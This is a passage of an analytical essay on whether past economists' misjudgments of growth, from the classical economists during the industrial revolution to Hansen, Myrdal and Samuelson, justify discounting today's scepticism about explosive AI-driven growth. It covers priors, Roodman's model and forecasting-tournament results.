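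In *The Communist Manifesto*, published in the same year as Mill's book, Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels wrote that the capitalist class had created greater productive forces in barely a century than all earlier generations together. They didn't expect capitalism to last, but they treated the enormous rise in output as a fact.

### Jevons and the coal supply

William Stanley Jevons, one of the leading economists of the next generation, argued in 1865 that the limit on growth was now coal. In *The Coal Question* he calculated that British coal consumption was growing 3.5 percent a year. At that rate it would rise from about 84 million tons in 1861 to about 2,600 million in 1961, and well before the end of the twentieth century Britain would have burned more coal than geologists thought it could reach. Jevons expected miners to dig deeper, which would make coal more expensive and slow British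 growth, but he didn't expect the mines to run dry.

Jevons argued that more efficient engines wouldn't save coal, because cheaper power would lead people to use more of it. He considered substitutes for coal but thought none were good enough. He wrote that without coal, Britain would fall back into "the laborious poverty" of earlier times, a phrase Wrigley borrows in *The Path to Sustained Growth*.

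Jevons was right that coal consumption couldn't grow 3.5 percent a year for another century. British coal output peaked in 1913 at 287 million tons, when his growth rate would have required about 500 million. But incomes kept rising because people found other fuels and used coal more efficiently. Like Ricardo, Jevons had identified a real limit but underestimated how far people could get around it.

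### Why the land limit did not hold

Historians have tried to explain why growth continued when these economists thought it couldn't. Wrigley argues that their theory was sound for the economy they knew, which he calls an organic economy because it got nearly everything from plants and animals. Land supplied energy as well as food, wool, leather and timber. People and draught animals, fed on crops, did the heavy work, and ironmasters smelted ore with charcoal. Land used for firewood or hay couldn't grow wheat, so each step in growth made the next one harder.

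Wrigley estimates that plants could have supplied Britain each year with at most the energy in 40 million tons of coal, and people could never have used a good part of that. Coal gave them access to energy that plants had stored over millions of years. He cites a rule of thumb that burning a ton of coal a year frees a hectare of land that would otherwise have to grow fuel. By the early nineteenth century, British mines were producing more than 20 million tons a year. Replacing that with firewood would have taken more than 20 million hectares, and Great Britain covers about 23 million.

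Coal replaced wood and muscle slowly. It could replace wood early on wherever a metal pan or a brick wall kept its fumes away from the product, as in boiling salt. Learning to smelt iron with coal took many decades of trial and error, and coal couldn't replace muscle until engineers had built useful steam engines. The table uses the estimates for England and Wales in Wrigley's article for VoxEU.

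| Decade | Coal's share of all energy used | Total energy used (1560s = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1561–70 | 11% | 1 |
| 1700–09 | 50% | 2.6 |
| 1750–59 | 61% | 3.5 |
| 1800–09 | 79% | 7.9 |
| 1850–59 | 92% | 28 |

The table also raises a difficulty for the defence of the classical economists. Coal already supplied more than half of the country's energy when Smith wrote, so the organic economy he is supposed to have described was already well in decline. Smith knew that coal was important, and remarked that British manufacturers had mostly settled near the mines because fuel was cheap there. But he, Malthus and Ricardo seem to have missed that coal was supplying energy that would otherwise have had to come from land.

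The economists who expected growth to stop had a good precedent. The Dutch had been the richest people in Europe, with productive farms, free markets and large supplies of peat. Their economy stalled in the late seventeenth century, and the share of the population living in towns fell from 34 percent in 1700 to under 30 percent in 1800. England had followed the Dutch pattern closely until then. Wrigley thinks it would probably have stalled too without coal.

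Other historians give coal less credit. The Times Higher Education review *Britons who saw coal fuel nation's rise and rise* objects that geology can't explain why English society encouraged markets and invention. In 2007, Gregory Clark and David Jacks concluded from coal prices and mine rents that having coal reserves added very little to English incomes, and that miners could have expanded output well before 1760 if demand had existed. Wrigley's account is more convincing on why growth could continue on such a scale than on why it began, and he says he is mainly explaining why it didn't slow down.

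Wrigley writes in *Energy and the English Industrial Revolution* that Smith, Malthus and Ricardo were "unanimous in dismissing the possibility" of an industrial revolution. That is probably too strong. Malthus did argue against people who believed in unlimited progress, but Smith and Ricardo described a limit to growth without discussing whether anything might remove it. This is closer to not having thought of the possibility than to rejecting it.

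### Did Smith notice?

At a 1976 conference for the bicentenary of *The Wealth of Nations*, the economic historian Charles Kindleberger argued that Adam Smith had missed the industrial revolution going on around him. Smith wrote nothing about the new cotton mills or the potteries. His example of a canal was one the French had finished in 1681, although the Duke of Bridgewater's canal had been carrying coal to Manchester since the 1760s.

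Kindleberger's critics, among them the historian of economics Samuel Hollander, think Smith followed industry closely. Much in the book supports them. Smith describes Scottish linen and Yorkshire woollens as growing manufactures, notes that wages had risen around Carron, the site of a large modern ironworks, and says better production of coarse metals had given workers cheaper tools. Liberty Matters (2026), an online discussion of Smith's work, quotes him on machines that "enable one man to do the work of many". He even thought the process reinforced itself, because a larger workforce divides into more specialized trades and has more people thinking about how to improve machinery.

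Smith also wrote too early for anyone to describe the effects of James Watt's commercial steam engines. The first ones started work in March 1776, the same month that *The Wealth of Nations* went on sale.

The two camps partly answer different questions. Smith clearly noticed manufacturing and machines, but nothing he wrote suggests he expected them to raise the limit on how rich a country could become.

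### How little growth there was to see

The national figures would not have changed his mind. Nicholas Crafts published these estimates of British growth in 1985, and Wrigley quotes them:

| Period | Growth of output per person, per year |
|---|---|
| 1700–60 | 0.31% |
| 1760–80 | 0.01% |
| 1780–1801 | 0.35% |
| 1801–31 | 0.52% |

Earlier historians believed the break was much sharper. Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole estimated in 1962 that output per person rose 87 percent between 1760 and 1831, but on Crafts's figures it rose by less than 30 percent. Later work by Crafts and Knick Harley also found slow growth. Stephen Broadberry and colleagues rebuilt the accounts from records of what farms and workshops produced, and they too found slow growth, averaging 0.48 percent a year from 1700 to 1870.

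If Crafts is right, output per person rose about 16 percent during the 67 years of Adam Smith's life (1723–1790). American output per person now rises that much in about eight years. A bad harvest or a war could easily hide such slow growth, and nobody was publishing national accounts that might have shown it.

The historian Joel Mokyr has used simple arithmetic to show why early growth figures were bound to look low. If modern industry makes up a tenth of an economy and grows 4 percent a year while the rest grows 1 percent, total growth starts at 1.3 percent and is still only 1.6 percent after 30 years. The modern part takes about 75 years to become as large as the rest, and even then the whole economy grows only 2.5 percent a year.

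Other signs were clearer. In earlier centuries, population growth as fast as that of the early 1800s would have sharply lowered living standards. This time output per person kept rising, and anyone who compared the censuses, which began in 1801, with the condition of the poor could have seen evidence against Malthus's theory. Some industries were changing even faster. British mills used about 22 million pounds of raw cotton in 1787 and 588 million in 1850, an increase of more than 5 percent a year.

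## Whether the comparison with the industrial revolution holds

People who use this history against today's sceptics rarely spell out their argument, but it goes roughly like this:

1. Economists who lived through the industrial revolution missed a tenfold rise in growth.
2. They missed it because they trusted precedent, and a model in which one fixed input, land, held everything back.
3. Today's economists doubt explosive growth for the same reasons.
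4. Their disbelief is therefore little evidence that it won't happen.

The tenfold rise in the growth rate depends on the starting date. The rate did rise that much between the late Middle Ages and 1850. But on Crafts's figures it less than doubled during the lifetimes of Malthus and Ricardo, and even by 1850 it was only about three times the rate of the early eighteenth century.

Their bigger mistake was to expect growth to end, when it has gone on for two centuries. The economic historian Robert Fogel (2005), in *Reconsidering Expectations of Economic Growth After World War II*, repeats a story that Simon Kuznets, a pioneer of national accounts, used to tell students. In the story, economists in 1850 wrote that the last decade's progress had been too great to continue, and economists at the end of the century wrote the same about the last fifty years. Kuznets's story doesn't name anyone,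 but it fits Mill fairly well. Today's sceptics expect growth to continue at about its usual rate and doubt that it will speed up, so a record of economists who wrongly expected it to stop is only indirect evidence against them.

### A sound model that lost its constraint

The best part of the analogy is the claim about land. *Malthus to Solow* (Hansen and Prescott, 2002) models an economy with two methods of production, one that needs land and one that doesn't. At first only the method that needs land is profitable. Technology improves, but the population grows along with it and living standards stay flat. Eventually progress makes the other method profitable too, firms start to use both, and living standards rise.

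A stripped-down version with only land and labour shows why nobody would see the change coming. If land's share of income is 30 percent, then

growth of output per person = growth of technology − 0.3 × growth of population

Suppose technology improves 0.1 percent a year. Any gain in living standards leads to more births, until the population is growing 0.33 percent a year and output per person has stopped rising. An economist with five hundred years of data would find that they fit Malthus's theory in every century. A production method that needs no land might be improving the whole time, but it wouldn't affect the output figures because nobody would use it until it became profitable.

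Machine labour could have little effect on growth until it becomes cheaper than human labour. AI adds little to GDP if it does a job at twice the cost of a person, or even at 1.1 times the cost. Decades of steady growth are therefore weak evidence about what will happen once machines are cheaper than people across most of the economy.

The same equation shows that removing land explains little of the rise in growth. Without land, the second term disappears and growth per person rises from zero to 0.1 percent a year. To reach 1 or 2 percent, technology has to improve much faster. The model's land constraint doesn't affect how fast technology improves, and Wrigley's account of coal doesn't explain the faster improvement either.

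Full automation would be a larger change. Labour earns about 60 percent of American income, twice the share assumed for land here, and the machines that replaced it could be multiplied by reinvesting output. In the earlier formula for a fully automated economy, growth can reach 20 percent without any improvement in technology. But the industrial revolution also suggests that another constraint may take over. Once land mattered less, the supply of workers and the difficulty of finding new ideas limited growth, which settled at about 2 percent at the frontier. After labour, the constraint might be energy, construction time or the few tasks that machines still can't do. History offers no evidence of the growth rate at which any of these would bind.

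### What today's economists have that Ricardo lacked

Ricardo's arithmetic left out the better farming methods that could offset poorer land, so a reader who thought he was too gloomy had no number to change to get a more hopeful result. Today's growth models, by contrast, allow for explosive growth. Sceptics rely most on Jones and Tonetti's model, but even in its simulation of an economy that behaves like the computer industry, income becomes infinite by 2060 if machines can eventually do everything. An economist can accept explosive growth without giving up any standard theory, by changing a few numbers such as the share of remaining tasks that machines take over each year.

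This seriously weakens the analogy but doesn't refute it, because economists' estimates could still repeat the old mistake. They estimate the elasticity of substitution and the speed of automation from decades in which no machine could replace people in general. Somebody who estimated Hansen and Prescott's model from the centuries before the switch would get every number right and still make a bad forecast. The third premise is also true of some of the economists in Karger and colleagues' survey, who reasoned from precedent alone and doubted double-digit growth because no developed economy has ever sustained it.

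Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that people who disagree about whether AI will transform society mostly disagree about how to read the history of technology, such as whether progress naturally accelerates and how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and much less about technical facts. This describes arguments about growth curves that run back to the Stone Age well. It fits the argument between Davidson and Benjamin Jones less well, because they disagreed about the value of an elasticity, and evidence has since narrowed the range of plausible values.

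### Forecasts that economists never had to answer

Nobody offered Smith or Ricardo a worked-out forecast of fast growth. Godwin and Condorcet gave no growth rates, Macaulay didn't explain what would make Britain so much richer, and Babbage had an explanation but no figures. The classical economists mostly failed to imagine the industrial revolution, rather than studying the case for it and finding a fault.

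Economists who have read the case for explosive growth from AI are better placed to judge it. Davidson's reviewers had a model, a threshold and a date to assess, and two of them still thought growth above 30 percent very unlikely. Their doubt deserves more weight than doubt that comes from failing to imagine such growth. The views of the whole profession don't necessarily deserve the same weight, since most economists have never looked at the argument.

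At least one earlier writer wrongly forecast runaway progress. According to Fisher and Severini, the American historian Henry Adams generalized the doubling rate of coal extraction into a "Law of Acceleration" in 1904. By 1909 he was predicting that technological progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Economists who ignored him were right to do so for more than a century, and the American economy grew about 2 percent in 2025. An argument that counts the sceptics of 1817 but leaves out those of 1909 will make scepticism look foolish.

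### How slow the industrial revolution was

Fogel, citing Kuznets, writes that the countries leading the industrial revolution took about 150 years to raise income per person tenfold. At 20 percent annual growth, the same increase would take less than 13 years.

The growth rate also rose slowly during the industrial revolution. If AI raised annual growth tenfold over a century, from 2 percent to 20, with the rate rising by the same proportion each year, growth would be 2.8 percent after 15 years, 6.3 percent after 50, and 10 percent after 70. Taken as a literal precedent, the industrial revolution therefore supports Moll and Imas's view of the next 15 years.

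Forecasters can reply that AI, unlike steam, would speed up its own adoption. That may well be true, but the industrial revolution isn't evidence for it. Growth per person in frontier economies has also stayed in single digits ever since, apart from recoveries after wars and slumps, so the precedent is for a large proportional increase from a tiny base. A rise in the growth rate of one percentage point over a century is weak evidence about whether it could rise by 18 points in a few decades.

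### Hansen and the stagnation that never came

One episode is a poor basis for judging a profession, but economists have misjudged growth several times since. In the usual first example, Alvin Hansen of Harvard told the American Economic Association in December 1938 that the great era of expansion was over, but the American economy then boomed.

Hansen's address, published as *Economic Progress and Declining Population Growth* (Hansen 1939), is less wrong than its reputation suggests. He estimated that population growth and the settlement of new territory had created perhaps half of the nineteenth century's investment opportunities, and both were coming to an end. He worried that without enough investment, recoveries would be weak and unemployment would stay high unless the government spent more. He didn't forecast slower growth in output per person, which he put at about 1.5 percent a year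 in the past. He said a stationary population could keep up that pace with half the usual investment, and that with full employment, growth could go well beyond anything yet seen.

His clearest error was about population. He relied on forecasts that the United States would add only about 5 million people in the 1940s, but it added 19 million. Events never cleanly tested his warning about employment. It was about what would happen if the government did too little, and federal spending rose from less than a tenth of GDP in 1938 to about a sixth or more through most of the 1950s.

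Hansen's followers are harder to excuse. Fogel counts 124 journal articles between 1941 and 1960 that dealt with secular stagnation, Hansen's name for the problem, even though by 1953 the economy had absorbed some 20 million soldiers and defence workers and unemployment was below 3 percent. In Western Europe, output per person grew about 3.8 percent a year during the post-war boom, twice what an economist would have predicted from the leading economies' long-run average of 1.9 percent.

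### Myrdal and Asia

Gunnar Myrdal, a Swedish economist who later won the Nobel Prize, spent ten years on *Asian Drama* (1968), a three-volume study of poverty in Asia. In *Rethinking Asian Drama*, Nayyar (2018) calls it deeply pessimistic. Myrdal thought that low incomes, poor health, old attitudes and weak institutions reinforced one another, and that governments were too "soft" to break this cycle because they couldn't stand up to powerful interests.

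Critics often contrast this pessimism with the rise of South Korea or China, but Myrdal left both out. His main subject was India and its neighbours. The table uses Fogel's figures for total GDP and yearly rates calculated from them.

| Economy | GDP in 1999 as a multiple of 1950 | Growth per year | Place in *Asian Drama* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 46.8 | 8.2% | Left out |
| South Korea | 38.9 | 7.8% | Left out |
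| Singapore | 36.7 | 7.6% | Left out |
| Hong Kong | 28.0 | 7.0% | Left out |
| China | 25.6 | 6.8% | Left out |
| Thailand | 23.7 | 6.7% | Brief |
| Japan | 16.1 | 5.8% | Left out |
| Malaysia | 15.6 | 5.8% | Brief |
| Indonesia | 9.5 | 4.7% | Some attention |
| India | 8.1 | 4.4% | Main subject |
| United States | 5.1 | 3.4% | |

India's population grew about 2 percent a year over this period, so its output per person grew only about as fast as that of the United States, and more slowly than Western Europe's. Myrdal's pessimism about India, the country he knew best, held up fairly well until the 1980s and much less well after that, while his pessimism about Thailand and Malaysia proved wrong sooner.

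Myrdal's mistake resembles Ricardo's. According to Nayyar, Myrdal assumed that poor countries would never be able to sell much abroad or attract foreign capital, but exports then drove much of Asia's growth. Myrdal also doubted that birth control would spread by itself as countries industrialized, according to *Asia*, Time's report on the book. Thai women had 5.0 children on average in 1970 and 1.7 in 2003, according to Fogel's figures.

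Myrdal was not alone. Fogel says that into the 1970s, economists widely believed East Asia's rising incomes were a fluke. He also says that demographers had predicted that birth rates in poor countries would follow death rates down after about 20 years, but leading demographers gave up on the theory almost exactly when birth rates began to fall. People who now infer from the slow productivity growth of the computer age that AI won't speed up growth could be making the same mistake, though they could also be right.

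### Samuelson and the Soviet Union

The best-known error in the other direction is in Paul Samuelson's *Economics*, for decades the standard American textbook. Marginal Revolution's *Soviet Growth & American Textbooks* (2010) describes how the 1961 edition put Soviet output at about half the American level and projected that it would overtake American output between 1984 and 1997. The 1980 edition gave dates between 2002 and 2012. Cafe Hayek's *Growing Fast and Getting Nowhere* (2006) adds that even the lowest Soviet growth rate in the textbook's graph was above the highest American one. A similar graph in 1970 started from the same ratio of two to one, although nine years of the projected growth should have narrowed it.

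Both blogs draw on the work of David Levy and Sandra Peart. Their *Soviet growth and American textbooks* (2011) found the same pattern in other textbooks, which also played down how uncertain the estimates were. According to Bet On It's *Why Were American Econ Textbooks So Pro-Soviet?*, Samuelson's textbook stated as late as 1989 that a socialist command economy "can function and even thrive".

Samuelson's projection overstated Soviet growth relative to American growth by only one to three percentage points a year, but that was enough to make a country that was falling behind appear about to take the lead. To go from half of American output in 1960 to equality by 1984, the Soviet economy had to grow 2.9 points a year faster than the American one. Reaching equality by 1997 required growing 1.9 points faster. CIA estimates quoted in the historian Marc Trachtenberg's *Assessing Soviet Economic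 Performance During the Cold War* (2018) put Soviet output at 48 percent of American output in 1961 and 51 percent in 1969, which is a lead in growth of about 0.8 points a year. A later CIA estimate put the ratio no higher in the early 1980s than in 1970.

The suddenness of the Soviet slowdown surprised specialists, but they changed their minds within a few years, while the textbooks repeated the old projection for two decades. Trachtenberg shows that in January 1964 the CIA reported a sharp slowdown, and that by 1966 Abram Bergson of Harvard, the leading academic in the field, was calling it a "very familiar fact".

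The projection relied on investment, as forecasts of explosive growth do. In the economist Brad DeLong's reconstruction of the reasoning, quoted in Econlib (2010), Soviet technology was worse than American technology, but the gap wasn't widening, and a dictatorship could hold down consumption and put the savings into machines until quantity made up for quality. Bryan Caplan objected that much of this investment was waste, and that a planned economy should have been expected to fall further behind in technology.

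The Solow model didn't clearly support the projection anyway. Suppose the Soviet economy would have been half the size of the American one if both had invested the same share of output. With capital's exponent at 0.4, investing twice the American share would eventually have raised Soviet output to about 80 percent of American output, where it would have stayed. To overtake the United States, the Soviet Union would have had to invest nearly three times the American share. Diminishing returns to capital limited the gains from extra investment, and full automation would remove them. But a fully automated economy could still have the problem Caplan raised, of wasting its investment on machines that make things nobody wants.

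### The size and direction of the errors

Fogel concludes that post-war forecasts were uniformly too pessimistic, but two of his own examples were too optimistic. He describes how economists in the 1960s and 1970s made a game of guessing when Soviet income per person would pass the American level, and how they did the same for Japan in the 1980s. Fogel was also too optimistic about car sales in China. Around 2000 he forecast that the country would be buying 45 million cars a year by 2025, and by 2005 he suspected that this was too low. Chinese buyers bought about 26 million vehicles in 2024. He also guessed that people in 2024 would look back on the economists of 2004 as pessimists, but American output per person grew only a little over 1 percent a year between those dates.

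Economists made each of these errors by expecting the recent past to continue. Hansen was writing after a decade of depression, Myrdal after a decade of disappointment in India, and Samuelson after a decade of fast Soviet growth. This supports a weaker version of the analogy. Economists are slow to see a change of trend in either direction, so their forecasts of 2 or 3 percent growth are poor evidence that no change is coming. But these errors don't justify routinely adjusting those forecasts upwards.

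All of these errors were far smaller than the one economists would be making about AI if they expected 2 percent growth and got 20. That error would be 18 points a year, or a factor of ten. Growth in Europe's post-war boom was about twice the old rate, and the Soviet projections missed by at most three points a year. The largest miss was in Asia, but even an economist who had expected no growth at all in Taiwan would have been wrong by only about eight points a year over the half century.

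People remember these mistakes because they were unusually bad, so ordinary errors have presumably been smaller. But growth at the frontier never rose tenfold in the twentieth century, so economists' record shows only that they are seldom wrong by more than a few percentage points when growth stays within its usual range. Only the industrial revolution has tested whether economists would recognize the start of a much larger change, and economists then had no growth statistics and no forecast to consider.

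## How strong a prior against explosive growth the record supports

One test in 250 years can't show how often economists miss a change that large. But anyone judging a forecast of explosive growth has to start from some probability, called a prior, before weighing the case for AI. People usually base a prior on how often similar things have happened, and the hard part is choosing which past cases count as similar, known as the reference class. The past 150 years suggest a low prior and the past 10,000 can suggest a much higher one, though neither period included machines that could do everything people do.

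### A century and a half of steady growth

The simplest way to turn a record into a probability is the rule of succession, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace applied to the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. If something has happened k times in n trials, the chance that it happens in the next trial is

(k + 1) / (n + 2)

Output per person at the frontier has grown about 2 percent a year for roughly 15 decades without a lasting break. Under Laplace's rule of succession, 15 decades without a break imply a 1/17 chance, or about 6 percent, of a break in the next decade. The chance of at least one break in the next m decades is m/(m + 16), or about 30 percent over seven decades.

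These numbers are too high as estimates of the chance of explosive growth, because a break could also be a long slump or a rise in growth to 3 percent. If one break in ten were a jump to 20 percent or more, the chance of explosive growth would be about 0.6 percent in the next decade and 3 percent over the next seven decades. The one in ten is a guess, and a record without any breaks offers no evidence for a better figure. The rule also assumes at the outset that every possible frequency of breaks is equally likely, so it would have given a 50 percent chance of a break in the first decade.

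The estimate also depends on what counts as a trial. If each decade in each country counts as one, 20 rich countries observed for 15 decades give 300 trials, and the chance of a break falls to 0.3 percent a decade. But those countries share their technology, so they are much closer to one case than to twenty.

Laplace said that his rule was for someone who knew only the count, and that anyone who understood why the sun rises should be far more confident that it will rise tomorrow. Economists also know more than the count, because they have a theory of why growth stayed slow when people did much of the work, as was true in all 15 decades. If machines took over the work, the next decade would not be another trial of the same kind.

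### Ten thousand years of acceleration

A longer record doesn't necessarily strengthen the prior against explosive growth, because the result depends on whether one counts centuries or doublings of output. Since farming began about 10,000 years ago, growth has risen very sharply once, in the industrial revolution. One increase in 100 centuries gives a 2/102 chance, or about 2 percent, of another in the next century. But on Hanson's estimates of doubling times, world output has doubled only about 20 times since farming began. One increase in 20 doublings gives a 2/22 chance, or 9 percent, of another during the next doubling, and about 24 percent during the next three, which would take until the 2090s at 3 percent growth.

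Counting doublings makes sense if growth depends on the size of the economy. In 1993 Michael Kremer, who later won the Nobel Prize, argued that for most of history it did, because of the loop between population and ideas described earlier. His model can be written as

growth rate = c × y^B

where y is population or output and c is a constant. If B is zero, growth is steady. Kremer found that B was about 1 for population, so that doubling the population doubled its growth rate. In 2020 David Roodman, a colleague of Davidson's at Open Philanthropy, fitted a version with random shocks to estimates of gross world product since 10,000 BCE. He got a B of about 0.55, which means that growth doubles each time output rises 3.5-fold.

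Any B above zero eventually makes output infinite. Leaving out the shocks, the time it takes for growth to rise from g₀ to g₁ is

(1/B) × (1/g₀ − 1/g₁)

| Growth at the start | Years until growth reaches 30%, with B = 0.55 |
|---|---|
| 2% | 85 |
| 3% | 55 |
| 3.5% | 46 |
| 7% | 20 |

In Roodman's model, growth had an even chance of reaching 30 percent a year by 2043. Davidson pointed out that the date was this early largely because the model put 2020 growth at 7 percent. The model calculates growth from the size of the economy, and output was by then large enough to imply a rate far above the actual 3 percent or so. When Davidson set the starting rate to 3.5 percent, the date moved to about 2075, and at 2 percent it moved to 2110 or later.

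A similar curve has already failed. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted such a curve to world population and calculated that it would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. That day passed with about 8.3 billion people alive and population growing less than 1 percent a year. The growth rate had peaked in the 1960s. The curve depends on the same feedback loop as Roodman's model, and smaller families have since broken that loop. Davidson concluded that Roodman's model might describe growth again if AI restored the loop, but that it can't be used to predict when that will happen.

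Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, doubted that long-run growth had followed a smooth curve at all. Most figures for ancient output are guesses at population multiplied by an assumed income close to subsistence. Garfinkel argued in 2020 that such data can't show whether growth sped up gradually before the industrial revolution or stayed slow and then jumped. He also pointed to radiocarbon evidence that farming brought separate surges in different regions, which doesn't look like one smooth process.

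Roodman conceded that growth may well have come in jumps rather than along a smooth curve, because his model, when fitted to data up to 1700, gave only about a 10 percent chance of output as high as it actually was in 1820. But he pointed out that jumps are no more reassuring, since Hanson had extrapolated from them and got a doubling time of weeks. Roodman argued only that giving his model even a little weight should raise the odds of extreme outcomes. Someone who gave it a 10 percent chance of being right, for example, would have to give 30 percent growth by 2043 at least a 5 percent chance. Ten percent seems generous, since growth has failed to accelerate for more than sixty years.

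### Ratios or differences

Davidson's report argued more simply from the long record that growth in world output had already risen tenfold, from about 0.3 percent a year to 3 percent, so another tenfold rise, to 30 percent, would have some precedent.

Benjamin Jones, in *Comments on "Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?"*, objected that the ratio depends on an ancient growth rate that nobody knows. If the old rate was 0.03 percent, growth has risen a hundredfold, and the same reasoning would make 300 percent plausible. If it was zero, the ratio is infinite. In either case, growth has risen by about three percentage points. He therefore thought history shows that growth can rise by about that much, and that nothing like a 30-point rise has ever happened.

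His evidence that growth was once very slow makes the ratio look even less reliable. American incomes are about 100 times the level at which people starve, so they can't have grown 2 percent a year for more than about 230 years. They have risen nearly 20-fold since the 1870s, so they can have risen only about fivefold in all earlier history. That is at most 0.016 percent a year over 10,000 years. The growth rate of income per person has therefore risen at least 120-fold, and another rise of that size would take it to about 250 percent a year, which hardly anyone would accept as a forecast.

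In reply, Davidson told a story about two economists in 1600. One, who turned out to be right, notes that growth has already risen from 0.03 to 0.3 percent, so a further rise to 3 percent shouldn't be ruled out. The other gives Jones's answer, that the ratio is uncertain and history shows only that growth can rise by 0.3 percentage points.

He also proposed counting only growth rates that lasted through several doublings of world output, which excludes a rate of zero. This helps less than it seems to, because Hanson's estimates for hunting and farming both meet the condition, and they imply that the growth rate rose about 270-fold from hunting to farming and 57-fold from farming to modern industry.

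The story about 1600 is persuasive partly because readers know that growth later rose. An economist who made the first argument in 1900, expecting growth to rise from 3 percent to 30, would have been wrong for more than a century. But Davidson used the story only to answer people who reject 30 percent growth out of hand, and it is adequate for that purpose.

Whether ratios or differences are the better guide depends on what drives growth. The second reviewer of Davidson's report described a case that favours ratios. If the number of AI researchers grew 20 percent a year, rather than the 2 percent possible for human researchers, productivity should grow about ten times as fast. Construction time favours neither ratios nor differences, because it limits growth to a particular rate, whatever the rate was before.

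The same reviewer, who had pointed out how wrong a forecaster in 1750 would have been, thought that expecting growth to stay at 1 to 4 percent also needs justification. The comparison with a child's weight was meant to show that a theory is a better guide than a trend. That is right, but doctors have also seen many other children stop growing, while economists have only one world economy to observe. Theory also matters more than the analogy suggests, because economists' leading explanation for slow growth predicts faster growth once machines do the research.

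### Two probabilities instead of one

The record is more useful to someone who splits the forecast in two, as Davidson did:

chance of explosive growth = chance of full automation × chance of explosive growth if it happens

This leaves out explosive growth with only partial automation, which some models allow. The 150 years of steady growth are good evidence that growth doesn't explode while people do much of the work. They provide very little evidence about the second factor, because full automation has never happened. With no trials, the rule of succession gives a probability of one half, which reflects only ignorance.

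Past automation provides some indirect evidence. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines went from doing a third of the tasks in American business to doing four fifths, and growth didn't speed up. That should lower the second factor somewhat, but in their model the dramatic effects come when machines take over the last fifth. *Explosive growth from AI automation* warns against putting much confidence in its even odds, partly because they rely on economic models in untested conditions. The record therefore supports a strong prior against explosive growth without full automation, but only a weak one if automation is full.

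Splitting the forecast also shows which news should change someone's mind. Suppose an economist gives full automation by 2060 a 40 percent chance, and explosive growth a 10 percent chance if that happens, for 4 percent overall. Then AI systems start running whole research projects by themselves, which the economist judges four times as likely in a world heading for full automation by 2060 as in one that isn't. By Bayes' rule, the odds of full automation rise from 2:3 to 8:3, or 73 percent, but the overall chance of explosive growth rises to only 7 percent.

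Suppose instead that one industry, robots included, becomes fully automated, and its output doubles every two years without its share of spending falling. If the economist judges this four times as likely if full automation would bring explosive growth than if it would not, the odds on the second factor rise from 1:9 to 4:9, a probability of 31 percent. The overall chance rises to 12 percent, or to 22 percent if both developments occur. Evidence of the same strength has a larger effect on the second factor because that factor starts lower and so has more room to rise. Nearly all the striking news about AI since 2022 has been about the first factor, so a sceptic can accept all of it and still give explosive growth a low probability.

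### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month tournament on risks to humanity. One question was whether world output would exceed its previous peak by more than 15 percent in any year before 2100, a lower bar than explosive growth. Participants had incentives to forecast accurately and explain their reasoning persuasively.

An August 2026 essay in Asterisk uses the result to show how little argument achieves. It says the median superforecaster began at 5 percent and ended at 2.5, while the median AI expert stayed at 25 percent, so that the experts' median went from five times the superforecasters' to twelve times. The final ratio should be ten, since 25 is ten times 2.5. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, by Hadshar and the organizers, gives the superforecasters' final median as 2.75 percent, which makes the ratio about nine. The essay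 also reports 89 superforecasters and 80 AI experts, but there were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, and many of the experts worked on other subjects, such as nuclear weapons and biological risks.

More importantly, the 25 percent is the median of only five people. The median for all the experts who answered was 19 percent. When the organizers asked the same question in a follow-up survey, the median was 5 percent among 23 AI experts and 3 percent among superforecasters. The follow-up offered no reward for accuracy, so it isn't clearly better evidence. But the gap shrank from ninefold to less than twofold in the larger sample, so it is a weak basis for a theory of why the two camps can't agree.

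| Median forecast | Superforecasters | All experts | AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Tournament* | | | |
| Artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2100 | 75% | 85% | 87% |
| Growth above 15% by 2100 | 2.75% | 19% | 25% |
| *Follow-up survey* | | | |
| AI that can fully replace human labour, or an equally profound change, by 2070 | 13% | 25% | 20% |
| "Transformative AI" by 2070 | 3.8% | 16% | 15% |
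| Growth above 15% by 2100 | 3% | 10% | 5% |

The tournament counted AGI as having arrived once the philosopher Nick Bostrom said it had. The groups barely differed on how likely that was. Dividing the second row by the first gives a rough chance of fast growth if AGI arrives, which is 4 percent for superforecasters, 22 percent for all experts and 29 percent for AI experts. Nearly all of the disagreement was therefore about how likely fast growth would be if AGI arrived.

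The survey asked about AI that could replace human labour, which is closer to full automation. The same division gives 29 percent for superforecasters and 75 percent for AI experts. Dividing one median by another is crude, but superforecasters seem to have been more doubtful that AGI would replace most workers than that replacing them would speed up growth.

The last two rows are a reason for caution about all these numbers. The survey defined transformative AI as growth above 15 percent, so both rows describe the same event, which can't be less likely by 2100 than by 2070. Yet the median probability was lower for 2100 in every group, and among AI experts it fell from 15 percent to 5. Respondents evidently answered differently depending on whether the question mentioned AI or only GDP.

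The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions with answers by mid-2025 and finds that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* adds that individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat either a rule that predicted no change or one that predicted trends would continue. This is some evidence for simple extrapolation over a few years, but many of the questions were about rare events or things that change slowly, where such rules do well until a trend breaks.

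### Why the two sides did not converge

*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a more intensive exercise that the institute ran next, in 2023. It brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median worried participant 31. Each side learned to summarize the other's arguments well.

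The Asterisk essay presents this exercise as a continuation of the argument about growth, but the participants were forecasting whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The worried group's median fell from 25 to 20 percent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. Many participants said the arguments weren't what had moved them. The results are evidence about how people argue over AI in general, and only indirect evidence about growth.

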